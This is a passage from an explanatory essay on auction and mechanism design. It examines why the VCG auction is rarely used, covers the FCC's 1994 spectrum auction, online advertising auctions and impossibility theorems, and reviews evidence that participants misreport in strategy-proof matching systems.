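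Rothkopf's referees asked him which of the thirteen reasons mattered most. He replied that this was like asking which of thirteen bullets had killed a shooting victim, and that the answer varied from one sale to another. His reply is sensible, but failures that vary from sale to sale, several of which can be repaired, do not show that the guarantee is structurally unreachable.

### When every condition holds and the seller earns nothing

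Ausubel and Milgrom's main objection applies even when every condition holds. In their example, a government offers two radio licences to three bidders. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and will pay $2 billion for it. Bidders 2 and 3 each want one licence and will pay $2 billion for it. Each bidder knows her own values, has enough money and reports honestly.

The auctioneer gives one licence each to bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of $4 billion. If bidder 2 had not taken part, the best total for the others would have been $2 billion, whether the government sold the pair to bidder 1 or one licence to bidder 3. With bidder 2 taking part, bidder 3 still gets $2 billion of value and bidder 1 gets none. Bidder 2 therefore doesn't reduce the others' total, so she pays nothing. Bidder 3 pays nothing for the same reason, and the government gives away two licences worth $4 billion.

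The government would have earned more with less competition. Without bidder 3, bidders 1 and 2 would have tied, and the winner would have paid $2 billion. The government would also have earned about $2 billion by selling the licences only as a pair in an ordinary ascending auction, since all three bidders would pay that much for the pair.

Let w(S) be the greatest total value, in billions of dollars, that the seller can create by dealing only with the bidders in S. Here w(1) = 2, w(1,2) = 2, w(1,3) = 2 and w(1,2,3) = 4. A truthful bidder's gain in a VCG auction equals the amount she adds to the total when she joins last. Bidder 2 therefore gains w(1,2,3) − w(1,3) = 2, and bidder 3 gains w(1,2,3) − w(1,2) = 2. Together they gain all 4, which leaves nothing for the seller. As a pair, however, they add only w(1,2,3) − w(1) = 2, because the first of them to join bidder 1 adds nothing and the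 second adds 2. Their gains total 4 because the auction credits each of them with the amount she would add by joining last.

Bidder 1 could offer the government, say, $1 billion for the pair, and both would be better off than under the auction's result. An outcome is in the *core* if no group of participants could do better by dealing only among themselves. Ausubel and Milgrom consider the seller's price competitive only if the outcome is in the core, and the VCG outcome here is not.

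The problem arises because bidder 1 wants the licences only together. Two items are *substitutes* for a bidder if raising the price of one never makes her want less of the other. Suppose each licence costs $0.9 billion. Bidder 1 buys both, because the pair costs $1.8 billion and is worth $2 billion to her. If the price of the first rises to $1.2 billion, the pair costs $2.1 billion and she no longer wants the second licence either. Economists call such items *complements*. If she valued each licence separately at $1 billion, they would be substitutes, since the price of one would not affect her demand for the other. Bidders 2 and 3 would still win, but each would pay $1 billion, because each would keep bidder 1 from a licence worth that much to her, and the government would receive $2 billion.

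Ausubel and Milgrom prove that this works in general. If the items are substitutes for every bidder, then the more bidders there already are, the less each new one adds to the total. The VCG outcome is then always in the core, an extra bidder never lowers revenue, and nobody can profit by using false names or by colluding with other losing bidders. Collusion can be profitable in the original example. If bidders 2 and 3 valued a single licence at only $0.5 billion each, they would both lose to bidder 1 by bidding truthfully, but if they agreed to bid $2 billion each, they would both win and pay nothing.

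Conversely, suppose the seller cannot rule out bidders who value each item independently, and at least one possible bidder does not treat the items as substitutes. Then the other bidders can have values that put the outcome outside the core, and values that make false names or collusion by losers profitable. This result doesn't show how often such values occur, and the zero-revenue example is an extreme case that its inventors chose to make the point. But complements are the main reason for allowing package bids, so the VCG auction is riskiest for a seller in the sales where it seems most useful.

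In the sale to honest bidders, the auction is truthful and efficient, so it fully meets the VCG theorem's guarantee. But the guarantee does not cover revenue, which the seller cares about. Changing how the bidders or the operator behave would not help, because both already behave as the theorem assumes. Selling the two licences as one lot would raise $2 billion, but it would create only $2 billion of value and might leave one licence unused. A seller who wants both efficiency and a competitive price needs a different guarantee.

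### What the US regulator chose in 1994

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio spectrum in the United States, allocated cellular licences by lottery in the 1980s. Evan Kwerel, the FCC economist who led the auction design, recalls in the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024) that the least valuable of these licences attracted about 400,000 applications. Many winners were speculators who resold their licences to telephone companies. In 1993 Congress authorised auctions, told the FCC to begin them by July 1994, and asked for "efficient and intensive use" of the spectrum.

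The FCC adopted a *simultaneous ascending auction*, based largely on a proposal by Milgrom and Robert Wilson and a similar one by McAfee. In each round, companies submit sealed bids on as many individual licences as they like. The FCC then announces the highest bid on each licence and a minimum for the next round, perhaps 5% or 10% higher. Bidding stays open on every licence until nobody wants to raise a bid on any of them. To stop companies from hiding their intentions until the end, an activity rule limits late bidding, so a company that has been bidding on ten licences cannot suddenly bid on eleven.

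The simultaneous ascending auction was designed to spare bidders the guesswork of bidding in New Zealand, where one of two neighbouring cellular blocks had sold for about five thousand times the price of the other. Two San Francisco mobile licences were nearly identical, and the FCC would not let one company own both. In this auction, a company that loses the lead on one such licence can switch to the other while it is still cheaper, which pulls the two prices together. Milgrom reports that similar licences sell for similar prices in these auctions.

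The FCC did not allow package bids, so a company that needed two licences together could win one and lose the other. Myers calls this aggregation risk. Mark Bykowsky, a government economist, had proposed a package auction to deal with this. According to Milgrom, most of those involved thought the proposal left too many details open for the FCC to evaluate it before the deadline. They also thought complements mattered less because each licence covered a large area. Milgrom now finds Bykowsky's argument more convincing for later auctions of smaller licences.

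Some people thought even the chosen design was too complicated to run. Milgrom's client, a company interested in the licences, would not pay for a demonstration, so Milgrom used his own money to hire a research assistant, who programmed the auction in two spreadsheets, and he gave Kwerel the disk. The first sale, in July 1994, raised $617 million for ten nationwide licences, according to the consultancy CEPA (2023), and observers widely considered it a success. Much of the detailed history comes from the designers themselves, who had an interest in the auction being seen that way. No theorem gives this design a guarantee to match that of VCG. For example, a company that wants two licences may stop bidding on the second to keep the price of the first one low.

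### Why the auction is rare

Complexity alone probably doesn't explain why VCG is rarely used, though it is a plausible factor because each bidder may have to value many packages. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that buyers have used other package auctions for school milk in Chile and bus routes in London. Buyers chose those auctions over VCG even though they pose similar problems of computation and valuation. The FCC's experience also suggests that officials will accept a complicated format if someone shows them that it works.

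Inertia can't explain why the FCC didn't choose VCG, because the agency had no auction division and no established method to defend, and the telephone companies had no fixed position on how an auction should work. Inertia does help explain why Google didn't adopt VCG for its search advertising. Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, describe how the company considered the switch in the summer of 2002, a few months after introducing a different auction. It dropped the idea because the existing auction was growing fast and needed its engineers, VCG was harder to explain to advertisers, and advertisers would have had to bid more than they were used to.

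Distrust matters most when the seller answers to the public. In New Zealand, voters could read that a company had offered NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000, an embarrassment that private sellers don't face. Bidders also have to trust the operator not to invent a second-highest bid, and this worry discourages some of them even when the operator is honest.

For large sales of dissimilar items, the risk of low revenue seems the strongest explanation for why VCG is rarely used. The zero-revenue problem remains even after a designer has dealt with complexity and distrust, and Ausubel and Milgrom consider it "decisive" against VCG for most practical purposes. However, their evidence is theorems and examples rather than a survey of sellers who considered VCG and rejected it. If they are right, VCG should be more common where items are substitutes and where bidders can state their values briefly.

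### Advertising auctions

Online advertising fits that description. In 2002 Google adopted the *generalized second-price auction* for search, which charges each advertiser the next-highest bid for every click. Suppose two positions on a web page attract 100 and 60 clicks a day, and three advertisers value a click at $5, $4 and $2. If everyone bids truthfully, the first advertiser pays $4 a click, or $400 a day, for clicks worth $500 to her. If she bids $3 instead, she drops to second place and pays $2 a click, or $120 a day, for clicks worth $300. Bidding below her true value therefore raises her daily gain from $100 to $180.

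Under VCG, her presence in the top position deprives the second advertiser of 40 clicks worth $4 each and the third of 60 clicks worth $2 each. She pays $160 + $120 = $280, which leaves her a gain of $220. In second place she would again gain only $180, so she does better by bidding her true value. Advertisers bid below their true values in the older auction, so a move to VCG would have required them to bid more.

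Several of the theorem's conditions are much easier to meet here. An advertiser states one value per click instead of a value for every package, and the auctioneer finds the best allocation by sorting the bids. Since each advertiser wants only one position on the page, the positions are substitutes, which rules out the zero-revenue problem. Varian and Harris, both of Google, say that treating a click as equally valuable in every position seems a good approximation. The condition about sequences is more doubtful, because advertisers bid in auctions all day and what they pay in one may limit what they can spend in the next.

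Varian and Harris report that Facebook was using a VCG auction for its advertisements in 2014. Google had returned to the idea in 2012 for contextual ads, which it matches to the text of a web page. By then it wanted to do more than rank ads, such as enlarging one highly relevant ad and dropping the other three. VCG could price this because its formula works for any set of possible outcomes. The system Google introduced late that year was "reasonably close" to a pure VCG auction, and Varian and Harris thought it was working well, though they gave no figures.

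Rothkopf's statement that nobody had run a general VCG auction in commerce is therefore out of date, but the use of VCG has not spread steadily since then. Google switched its advertising exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, and in 2021 announced the same change for AdSense, which places ads on other publishers' pages. Spectrum sellers have kept the simultaneous ascending auction or moved to package-bid formats, some of which use part of the VCG price rule without keeping its guarantee.

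## Checking whether the conditions can hold together

Ausubel and Milgrom's sale of two licences to three honest bidders met all ten conditions of the VCG theorem, which shows that the conditions are consistent with one another. But real sales have further requirements, and it matters more whether the conditions can hold alongside those. A marketplace may have to run without a subsidy, an auctioneer has to name the winners in a reasonable time, and the sale has to work with whatever budgets and information the bidders have.

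A mechanism is any set of rules that turns people's reports into an outcome and payments. A conflict between conditions is *logical* if no mechanism has all the required properties. It is *computational* if a suitable mechanism exists but nobody can run it at the size needed. It is *practical* if each condition holds in some real sale, but the steps that make one true make another false. Only a logical conflict rules out every design. A computational conflict may disappear when there are fewer items, and a new invention sometimes resolves a practical one.

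### One buyer and one seller

The best-known logical conflict involves only two people. A seller owns an object worth s to her, a buyer values it at b, and each knows only their own value. Suppose s and b are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An efficient mechanism transfers the object whenever b is greater than s.

VCG does this, but it loses money. The buyer pays s, the loss he causes the seller, and the seller likewise receives b. If s is 0.3 and b is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.7, and somebody else must supply the remaining 0.4. The shortfall is always b − s, the whole gain from the trade, so the expected subsidy equals the expected gain, 1/6.

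Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other mechanism avoids the problem. They required only that honesty be each trader's best policy on average when the other is honest, which is a weaker guarantee than VCG provides. They also required that no trader who knows her own value expects to lose by taking part. If the two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap, then no mechanism that meets both requirements can be efficient without outside money.

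Suppose values lie between 0 and 1. As in the derivation of the VCG price, an honest trader's expected gain must rise at a rate equal to her chance of trading. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value b trades with probability b, the chance that s is lower. His expected gain must then be at least b²/2, which averages 1/6 over all values of b. A seller trades with probability 1 − s and must expect a gain of at least (1 − s)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they need an average gain of 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outside source must supply the other 1/6.

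For other distributions, let F(t) be the chance that the seller's value is below t, and G(t) the chance that the buyer's value is below t. The smallest sufficient subsidy is the integral of F(t)(1 − G(t)) from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest, which is positive whenever the ranges overlap.

Like the uniqueness result for VCG, the theorem covers haggling and other formats with several rounds. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the best mechanism without a subsidy trades only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4. A simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied gives the same result. Both traders write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium the seller asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2b/3 + 1/12. A seller with s = 0.3 asks for 0.45 and a buyer with b = 0.5 offers about 0.42, so they don't trade, even though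 a trade would be worth 0.2.

An outsider could also set a price of 1/2 and let the two trade if both agree. Neither can influence the price, so neither has any reason to lie.

| Mechanism | Expected gains | Share of maximum | Subsidy | When honesty is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1/6 | 100% | 1/6 | Whatever the other does |
| Trade only if b − s is at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% | None | On average, if the other is honest |
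| Fixed price of 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% | None | Whatever the other does |

A designer can also keep full efficiency without a subsidy by giving up voluntary participation. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite mechanisms by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that do this. Under these mechanisms, some traders would expect to do better by not taking part.

The conditions of an impossibility theorem need the same scrutiny as those of a guarantee. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example that their own theorem doesn't cover. The seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and all four combinations are equally likely. Trade is worthwhile only between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces exactly that trade. But if every value in between is also possible, however unlikely, the theorem applies again.

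The theorem also assumes that each trader's utility is linear in money. VCG needs the same condition, and Ausubel and Milgrom suspect that it often fails. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that two traders can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what the object is worth to them. An impossibility result, like a guarantee, may therefore not apply when one of its conditions fails in practice.

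### Private budgets

VCG stops being truthful when bidders have budgets, which is a reason to look for another auction. *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits* (Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan, 2012) studies sales of identical items in which each bidder has a value per item and a limit on total spending. It requires only *Pareto optimality*, meaning that no other affordable outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off, counting the seller. It does not require efficiency in the VCG sense, because the bidder with the highest value may be unable to pay.

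If there are at least two items and the budgets are private, no deterministic auction is both Pareto optimal and truthful about values and budgets. The theorem assumes that bidders never pay more than their value or budget and that the auctioneer does not pay out more than it collects.

If the seller knows the budgets, Ausubel's ascending auction has all these properties, and with two bidders it is the only auction that does, apart from how it breaks ties. An auction that had these properties with private budgets would also have them with public ones, so with two bidders it would have to be Ausubel's. But a bidder can manipulate Ausubel's auction when budgets are private.

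Suppose there are two licences, each worth $1,000 to either bidder. Bidder 1 has $100 and bidder 2 has $140. Once the price passes $50, bidder 1 can no longer afford two licences, so bidder 2 gets one for $50 and has $90 left. When the price passes $90, bidder 2 drops out, and bidder 1 gets the other licence for $90. If bidder 1 instead claims to have $110, bidder 2 pays $55 for the first licence and drops out at $85. Bidder 1 then pays $85 instead of $90. Adding more bidders doesn't help the designer, since the extra ones might have no money and no interest in the licences.

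The theorem does not cover sales of a single item, and other auctions have the desired properties if each bidder wants only one item. A randomised mechanism also works for a good the seller can divide into arbitrarily small shares. Dobzinski and colleagues left open whether randomisation could help with indivisible items. A seller might also try to avoid the theorem by asking for bank statements to make budgets public, but Dobzinski and colleagues note that a company's budget often doesn't simply reflect how much cash it can raise.

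### Information that matters to rivals

Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, studied sales in which a bidder's information has several parts, some of which affect what the item is worth to others. In a simplified version of one of their examples, two companies bid for an oil field. The field is worth, to each company, the value of the oil plus whatever that company can save by using equipment it already owns. Only company 1 has tested for oil, and company 2 would save 5.

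| | Company 1's savings | Oil, from company 1's test | Value to company 1 | Value to company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Case 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

Company 1 should get the field in case 1 and company 2 should get it in case 2. But company 1 faces the same decision both times, which is whether to buy something worth 8 at a price its own report does not affect. Unless the price is exactly 8, company 1 will make the same choice in both cases, so the field will go to the wrong company in one of them.

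Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem is stronger than the example because it holds even if honesty only has to be best on average and the seller can spend any amount on subsidies. If bidders' information is independent and has two or more dimensions, efficient mechanisms exist only when the parameters satisfy an exact equation that almost any small change would break. Private values are one of the exceptions. If each bidder's information is a single number, efficient mechanisms can exist, roughly when that number affects the bidder's own value more than her rivals' values.

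They regard independence as the most restrictive assumption, and it is doubtful for oil, since tests of the same field are likely to give similar results. They suspect correlated information would make some efficient mechanisms possible, but they say the mechanisms other economists had proposed for it were not very intuitive and could require unlimited payments.

A later theorem sounds even more severe. In *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (2006), Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues required honesty to be best whatever information the others have, not only on average. They proved that when each person's information has several dimensions and matters to others, the only deterministic rules that generally meet this requirement are constant, meaning they pick the same outcome regardless of what anyone reports.

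The theorem does not apply to most ordinary auctions. Bikhchandani (2006) points out in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods* that the proof needs at least two people to care about the difference between any two outcomes. If a painting goes to buyer 1 instead of staying with the seller, buyer 2 has no reason to care. Bikhchandani constructs a workable auction for one object under reasonable assumptions, though the seller keeps the object when the two highest values are close. The theorem is more relevant to spectrum sales, where a telephone company may care a great deal about which competitor wins a licence.

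### When nobody can find the best allocation

VCG faces two computational difficulties. First, fifty licences form more than a quadrillion packages, so a bidder whose values follow no simple pattern could never finish writing those values down. Second, the auctioneer has to choose the winners by finding the set of non-overlapping packages with the highest total bid. Even if each bidder names only one package, this problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no method can solve every case in a time that grows moderately with its size, unless P = NP, meaning that whenever people can check a solution quickly, they can also find one quickly. *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) notes that VCG needs n + 1 such exact optimisations for a sale with n bidders. One chooses the winners, and the others work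 out what would have happened without each bidder.

An auctioneer might settle for a fast method that usually comes close to the best allocation. Suppose bidder 1 bids 10 for items A and B together, bidder 2 bids 9 for A, and bidder 3 bids 9 for B. The best allocation gives A to bidder 2 and B to bidder 3, for a total of 18. A fast method that accepts the highest bid first, then the next-highest that still fits, gives both items to bidder 1.

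Bidder 2 gets nothing if she tells the truth. If she bids 11, the method accepts her bid first, rejects bidder 1's and then accepts bidder 3's. Under the VCG formula, she pays the others' total without her (10) minus their total with her (9). She therefore pays 1 for an item worth 9 to her and gains 8 by lying. Lying is risky, because if bidder 3 had not bid, she would have paid 10 and lost 1.

The auctioneer can restore truthfulness in this example by charging each winner the lowest bid that would still have won, instead of the VCG price. Bidder 2 would then have to pay 10 to win A, so she has no reason to lie. This pricing works when each bidder wants only one known package. However, the items still go to bidder 1 here, and the total is still 10. The auctioneer can instead keep the VCG price and consider only a short list of allocations fixed in advance. The truthfulness proof still holds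 if he finds the exact best allocation on the list. For example, if the list contains only allocations that give everything to one bidder, the result is a second-price auction for the whole lot, and the total here is again only 10.

Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer (2008), in *On the hardness of being truthful*, proved that losses of this sort can be unavoidable. In their problem, a community chooses a fixed number of projects from a list, and everyone shares the result. If choosing some projects never makes another more valuable to anyone, a simple procedure that keeps adding the best remaining project always achieves at least 63% of the maximum total value. With unlimited computing time, VCG would be truthful and achieve 100%. They proved that any procedure that is both truthful and fast must fall far short of that maximum. They proved one version of the theorem for limits on computing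 and another for limits on communication.

A similar result about how much communication truthful auctions need took longer to prove. In 2020 Assadi and colleagues found the first gap between truthful auctions and ordinary procedures, for two bidders who each value a package at the highest total it gets from any of several price lists. With a manageable amount of communication, an ordinary procedure can guarantee 3/4 of the best total value, but no deterministic truthful auction can guarantee more than 179/240, only 1/240 less.

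In *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found a wider gap for three bidders, with limits of 0.366 for truthful auctions and 1/2 for ordinary procedures. To see where 0.366 comes from, suppose one bidder wants only a particular package S, and the other two could together get a value of c from the items. The auction has to quote the first bidder a price p for S. If S is worth slightly more than p to her, she buys it, and what remains may be almost worthless to the others, so the total value may be about p when c was possible. If S is worth slightly less than p, she doesn't buy it, and the best total may have been c + p, but with limited communication the auction can guarantee only c/2 from the other two. The best price makes the two ratios, p/c and (c/2)/(c + p), equal at about 0.366. The full proof also has to show that bidders could not resolve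 this uncertainty by exchanging a manageable number of messages.

In these two results, "truthful" means that honesty is best as long as rivals behave like honest bidders with some set of values. Vickrey's guarantee holds however rivals behave, and *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) shows how much harder that is to achieve. If items are substitutes for every bidder, the auctioneer can find the VCG allocation and prices by asking a manageable number of questions. But when bidders answer in turn, a rival can react to earlier answers. He might compete fiercely if Alice answers honestly and stay out if she lies, which no honest bidder would do, so Alice may do better by lying. Sealed reports would prevent this, but each might have to contain a value for every package.

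Qiu proved that as the number of items grows, a deterministic auction that withstands such behaviour and uses manageable communication can guarantee only a shrinking share of the best total. This holds even when the items are substitutes, the case where VCG otherwise works best. The proved limit falls slowly, halving only when the number of items grows about 128-fold.

### Repairs that undo each other

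Practical conflicts rarely come with a proof. They appear when someone lists the available repairs and asks what else each would change.

| Repair | What it helps | What it may harm |
|---|---|---|
| Announce all bids publicly | Bidders can check the price | Banks and suppliers learn how much the winner gained |
| Raise prices in rounds | Bidders value fewer packages | Rivals can signal to each other through their bids |
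| Accept payment in instalments | Budgets matter less | A winner can go bankrupt instead of paying, which makes overbidding safer |
| Combine several sales into one | Bids no longer depend on a later sale | Bidders face more packages, and the auctioneer a harder optimisation |

These harms are possible rather than certain, and they vary in size. Instalments carry little risk if every bidder is a well-funded public company, and rounds are safer if the auctioneer hides who made each bid. Better tools can also remove a conflict, as encryption might for the one over public bids. The conflicts among the known repairs are therefore not a proof like the trilemma that Akbarpour and Li established about operators of revenue-maximising auctions.

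### The theory of the second best

If the conditions cannot all hold, meeting more of them can make the outcome worse. In the example of the fast method, the auctioneer failed to meet one of the theorem's conditions, exact optimisation. When bidder 2 met another by reporting honestly, the total value was 10, compared with 18 when she lied.

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster stated the general principle in a 1956 article on economic policy in the *Review of Economic Studies* (Gradoz, 2025, *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*). An ideal economy meets several conditions, such as that no firm can influence prices and that no firm harms bystanders. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something prevents one of these conditions from holding, the best attainable outcome will generally violate others as well. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* explains that, as a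 result, when there are two or more violations, removing one may not help and adding another might.

A polluting monopoly is a standard illustration. Suppose buyers value the q-th unit of a product at 10 − q, and each unit costs 2 to make and causes 3 of damage to the neighbours. Competing firms would sell at a price of 2 and produce 8 units, giving a total net benefit of 8 after subtracting the damage. A monopolist would restrict output to 4 units to keep the price up, and the net benefit would be 12. The ideal output is 5 units, with a net benefit of 12.5. Breaking up the monopoly without dealing with the pollution would reduce the net benefit from 12 to 8, but competition combined with a tax of 3 per unit would achieve the ideal.

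Economists disagree about what follows for policy. Ng argued that when neither the ideal nor the second-best outcome is attainable, meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is still the best policy in many circumstances. Lipsey rejects this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012) because the effect of any one change depends on its context. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), Lipsey objects that general rules for piecemeal improvement often rest on models that include only a few of an economy's actual distortions. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* criticizes the whole approach as filling "imaginary economic boxes".

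Under the theory, an auction that meets nine of ten conditions is not necessarily better than one that meets eight. Only a study of the particular sale can show which gives the better outcome. This does not imply that partial repairs usually do harm. Stopping an auctioneer from inventing bids, for example, is probably a good idea in almost any sale.

### How much the worst cases matter

A proof of impossibility needs only one bad case, which may be rare or mild. For trade between two people, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best mechanism without a subsidy secures at least half of the possible gains, as long as the buyer's and seller's values are independent. No higher guarantee is possible in general, but the cases that come close to one half use specially constructed distributions. If the buyer's distribution meets a technical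 condition, which the uniform distribution does, the guarantee rises to about 72%. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) extends the bound of one half to markets with many possible pairs of traders.

The best mechanism depends on the distributions of values, so another condition is that the designer knows them. A fixed price requires less knowledge. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, a fixed price between the two medians loses at most half of the possible gains. Estimating the medians takes far less data than estimating a whole distribution.

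The conflict also fades as the number of traders grows. Suppose three sellers have costs of 1, 2 and 3, and three buyers have values of 9, 8 and 4. Efficient trade would include all six and create a gain of 15. The organiser can leave out the least valuable trade, between the seller at 3 and the buyer at 4, and use their cost and value as prices. The other two buyers each pay 4, and the other two sellers each receive 3. Nobody can gain by lying. The total gain is 14, of which the organiser keeps 2. In a market with hundreds of traders, one lost trade would hardly matter. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists papers, going back to 1985, that establish that trade approaches full efficiency in large markets. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem therefore matters most in one-off deals, such as the sale of a company to its only plausible buyer.

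In the proofs behind the computational results that Qiu builds on, each bidder has an exponentially long list of acceptable packages, and the auction has to discover which bidder's list contains a special one. No real company could write such a list. Ron and colleagues note that if bidders can describe their values briefly, VCG needs only a manageable amount of communication. Advertisers, for example, state one value per click. Choosing the winners may still be NP-hard, but NP-hardness concerns the hardest possible cases, and a particular sale may be much easier.

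Randomisation helps too. For several common kinds of bidders without complements, the best known randomised truthful auctions lose only a factor that grows extremely slowly with the number of items, while the best known deterministic ones lose a factor close to the square root of that number. Some of the randomised auctions post a price for each item and let bidders choose in turn. Assadi and colleagues point out that such auctions do better than the supposed limits on fast truthful mechanisms. Under the definition used for those limits, an auction is slow if its bidders might struggle to pick their favourite package from a price list. The posted-price auctions assume that bidders can make this choice.

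## Checking whether participants and operators will behave as assumed

Vickrey proved that a bidder in a second-price auction does best by bidding her true value, but the proof doesn't show that she will realise this. If enough people misreport, the items can go to the wrong bidders even though honesty would have served everyone better.

### Bids in the laboratory

Economists can observe misreporting in the laboratory because the experimenter sets the prize's value for each subject. A subject might learn that a prize is worth $10 to her, submit a bid, and receive $10 minus the price if she wins. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, found that 62% of bids in second-price auctions were above the bidder's value, 30% were within five cents of it, and 8% were below.

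Bidding too high is an easy mistake to keep making. Suppose the subject bids $12 for her $10 prize. If the highest rival bid is $8, she wins and pays $8, just as she would have with a bid of $10. If it is $13, she loses either way. Only a rival bid between $10 and $12 costs her anything, and then at most $2, so in most rounds she sees no sign of her mistake. Practice seems to remove only the bias toward high bids. *Behavior in Second-Price Auctions by Highly Experienced eBay Buyers and Sellers* reports that in sealed-bid auctions held over the internet, the experienced bidders were no more likely to bid too high than too low, but still tended not to bid their values.

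### Truthful matching outside the laboratory

Laboratory stakes are usually a few dollars, and people may take more care when choosing a career. Several countries assign students or doctors to places by *deferred acceptance*. Each applicant ranks the programmes, and the algorithm first sends her application to her top choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the others, who move on to their next choices. A programme can later drop someone it kept if an applicant it prefers applies. An applicant who tries for a long shot and fails therefore has the same chance at her second choice as if she had ranked it first, which makes the procedure truthful for applicants.

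Researchers usually can't tell whether a ranking is honest, since only the applicant knows what she prefers. The Israeli match for graduate programmes in psychology is an exception, because some programmes list the same place twice, with and without a scholarship. The scholarship is prestigious and has no conditions, and the programmes never see the applicants' lists, so anyone who lists only the unfunded place, or ranks it above the funded one, is almost certainly misreporting. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, found this in 137 of 704 relevant lists, although every letter and email about the match had advised applicants to tell the truth.

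Researchers have run similar tests in two other countries. In Victoria, Australia, applicants could apply for the same course at full price or with a government subsidy of about 60%. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic ‘Mistakes’*, counted applicants who listed only the full-price version although they had room on their list for both. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, counted Hungarian applicants who passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver.

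| Admissions system | Misreports | Misreports that cost the applicant something |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli psychology, 2014–2015 | 19.5% of relevant lists | 3 to 10 of 130 applicants |
| Victoria, 2007 | 1,009 applicants, or 35% of those who could have made this mistake | 14 to 201 of the 1,009 |
| Hungary | 11% of applicants | 12.3% to 18.7% of these choices, at an average cost of $6,600 |

For Israel and Victoria, the lower figure assumes that an honest applicant would have ranked the better version just above the worse one, and the upper figure assumes she would have ranked it first.

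Most of these mistakes were harmless because the applicant had little chance of the better place anyway. Israeli applicants whom no programme would accept were more than twice as likely to misreport, and those who explained why often mentioned slim chances. However, these tests detect only one kind of misreport. They miss an applicant who ranks a safe programme above her real favourite, which could harm her much more.

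Harmless misreports also do little damage to the overall assignment. In *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents*, Artemov, Che and He (2023) study a large market in which applicants make only mistakes that barely matter to them. Almost all of them may misreport, yet the result must be close to the *stable* matching, in which no applicant and programme would both rather have each other than what they got. The assumption that applicants report truthfully can therefore be false for nearly everyone while the conclusion it supports remains approximately true. Mistakes can matter more in a laboratory auction, where a few high bids can change the price.

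Graduating medical students in the United States have for decades found their first hospital posts through a matching system. Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed 579 students at 23 medical schools just after they had submitted their rankings. About 17% said that their ranking was not their true order of preference, but only 5% gave strategic reasons. Most of the others mentioned things like family or location, which an economist would count as part of a person's preferences, so 5% is the safer estimate of misreporting. Those 5% almost certainly had nothing to gain from it. The match departs slightly from the textbook algorithm, but simulations of five years of data found that only 0 to 9 applicants a year, out of at least 20,000, could have gained by misreporting.

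Surveys depend on people admitting to a misreport, and only about half of the Israeli misreporters did so when asked. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, avoided this problem by giving 1,714 medical students a paid exercise within days of the real match. Each student ranked five imaginary hospital programmes, knowing that a place at the best would earn a $50 gift card and a place at the worst $7.50. The exercise used the same algorithm they had just used in the real match, but 23.3% did not list all five programmes in order of value. They earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest. Part of that gap is due to the test scores that the experimenters randomly assigned to students, since a low score both reduced earnings and made misreporting more common.

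Distrust of the operator explains little of this, since 97.3% of the students trusted the matching organisation to run its algorithm honestly. Better explanations may help somewhat. Students who had taken advice from the organisation's website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank the programmes correctly, though they may also have been more careful people. In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues tested different descriptions in an experiment and found small effects on average. Participants who understood strategyproofness well enough did report truthfully at very high rates. The failure can therefore be fixed for an individual, but nobody has yet found a description that fixes it for a whole population.

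### Making the best strategy obvious

Instead of explaining a procedure better, designers can choose one that needs less explanation. In an *ascending clock auction*, a displayed price rises steadily, and bidders can quit at any time. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the final rival quit. A bidder who plans to quit when the price reaches her value will win in the same cases, and at the same price, as with an honest sealed bid. Yet people make fewer mistakes with the clock. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), the economist Shengwu Li proposed a definition that distinguishes the two formats.

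Let S be the truthful strategy, S′ any other strategy, and u the participant's gain. A mechanism is truthful in the ordinary sense if

u(S′, r) ≤ u(S, r) for every r,

where r is what everyone else does. The participant compares the two strategies against the same behaviour by her rivals. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, at any point where S and S′ could first part ways,

the maximum of u(S′, r) over all r ≤ the minimum of u(S, r) over all r,

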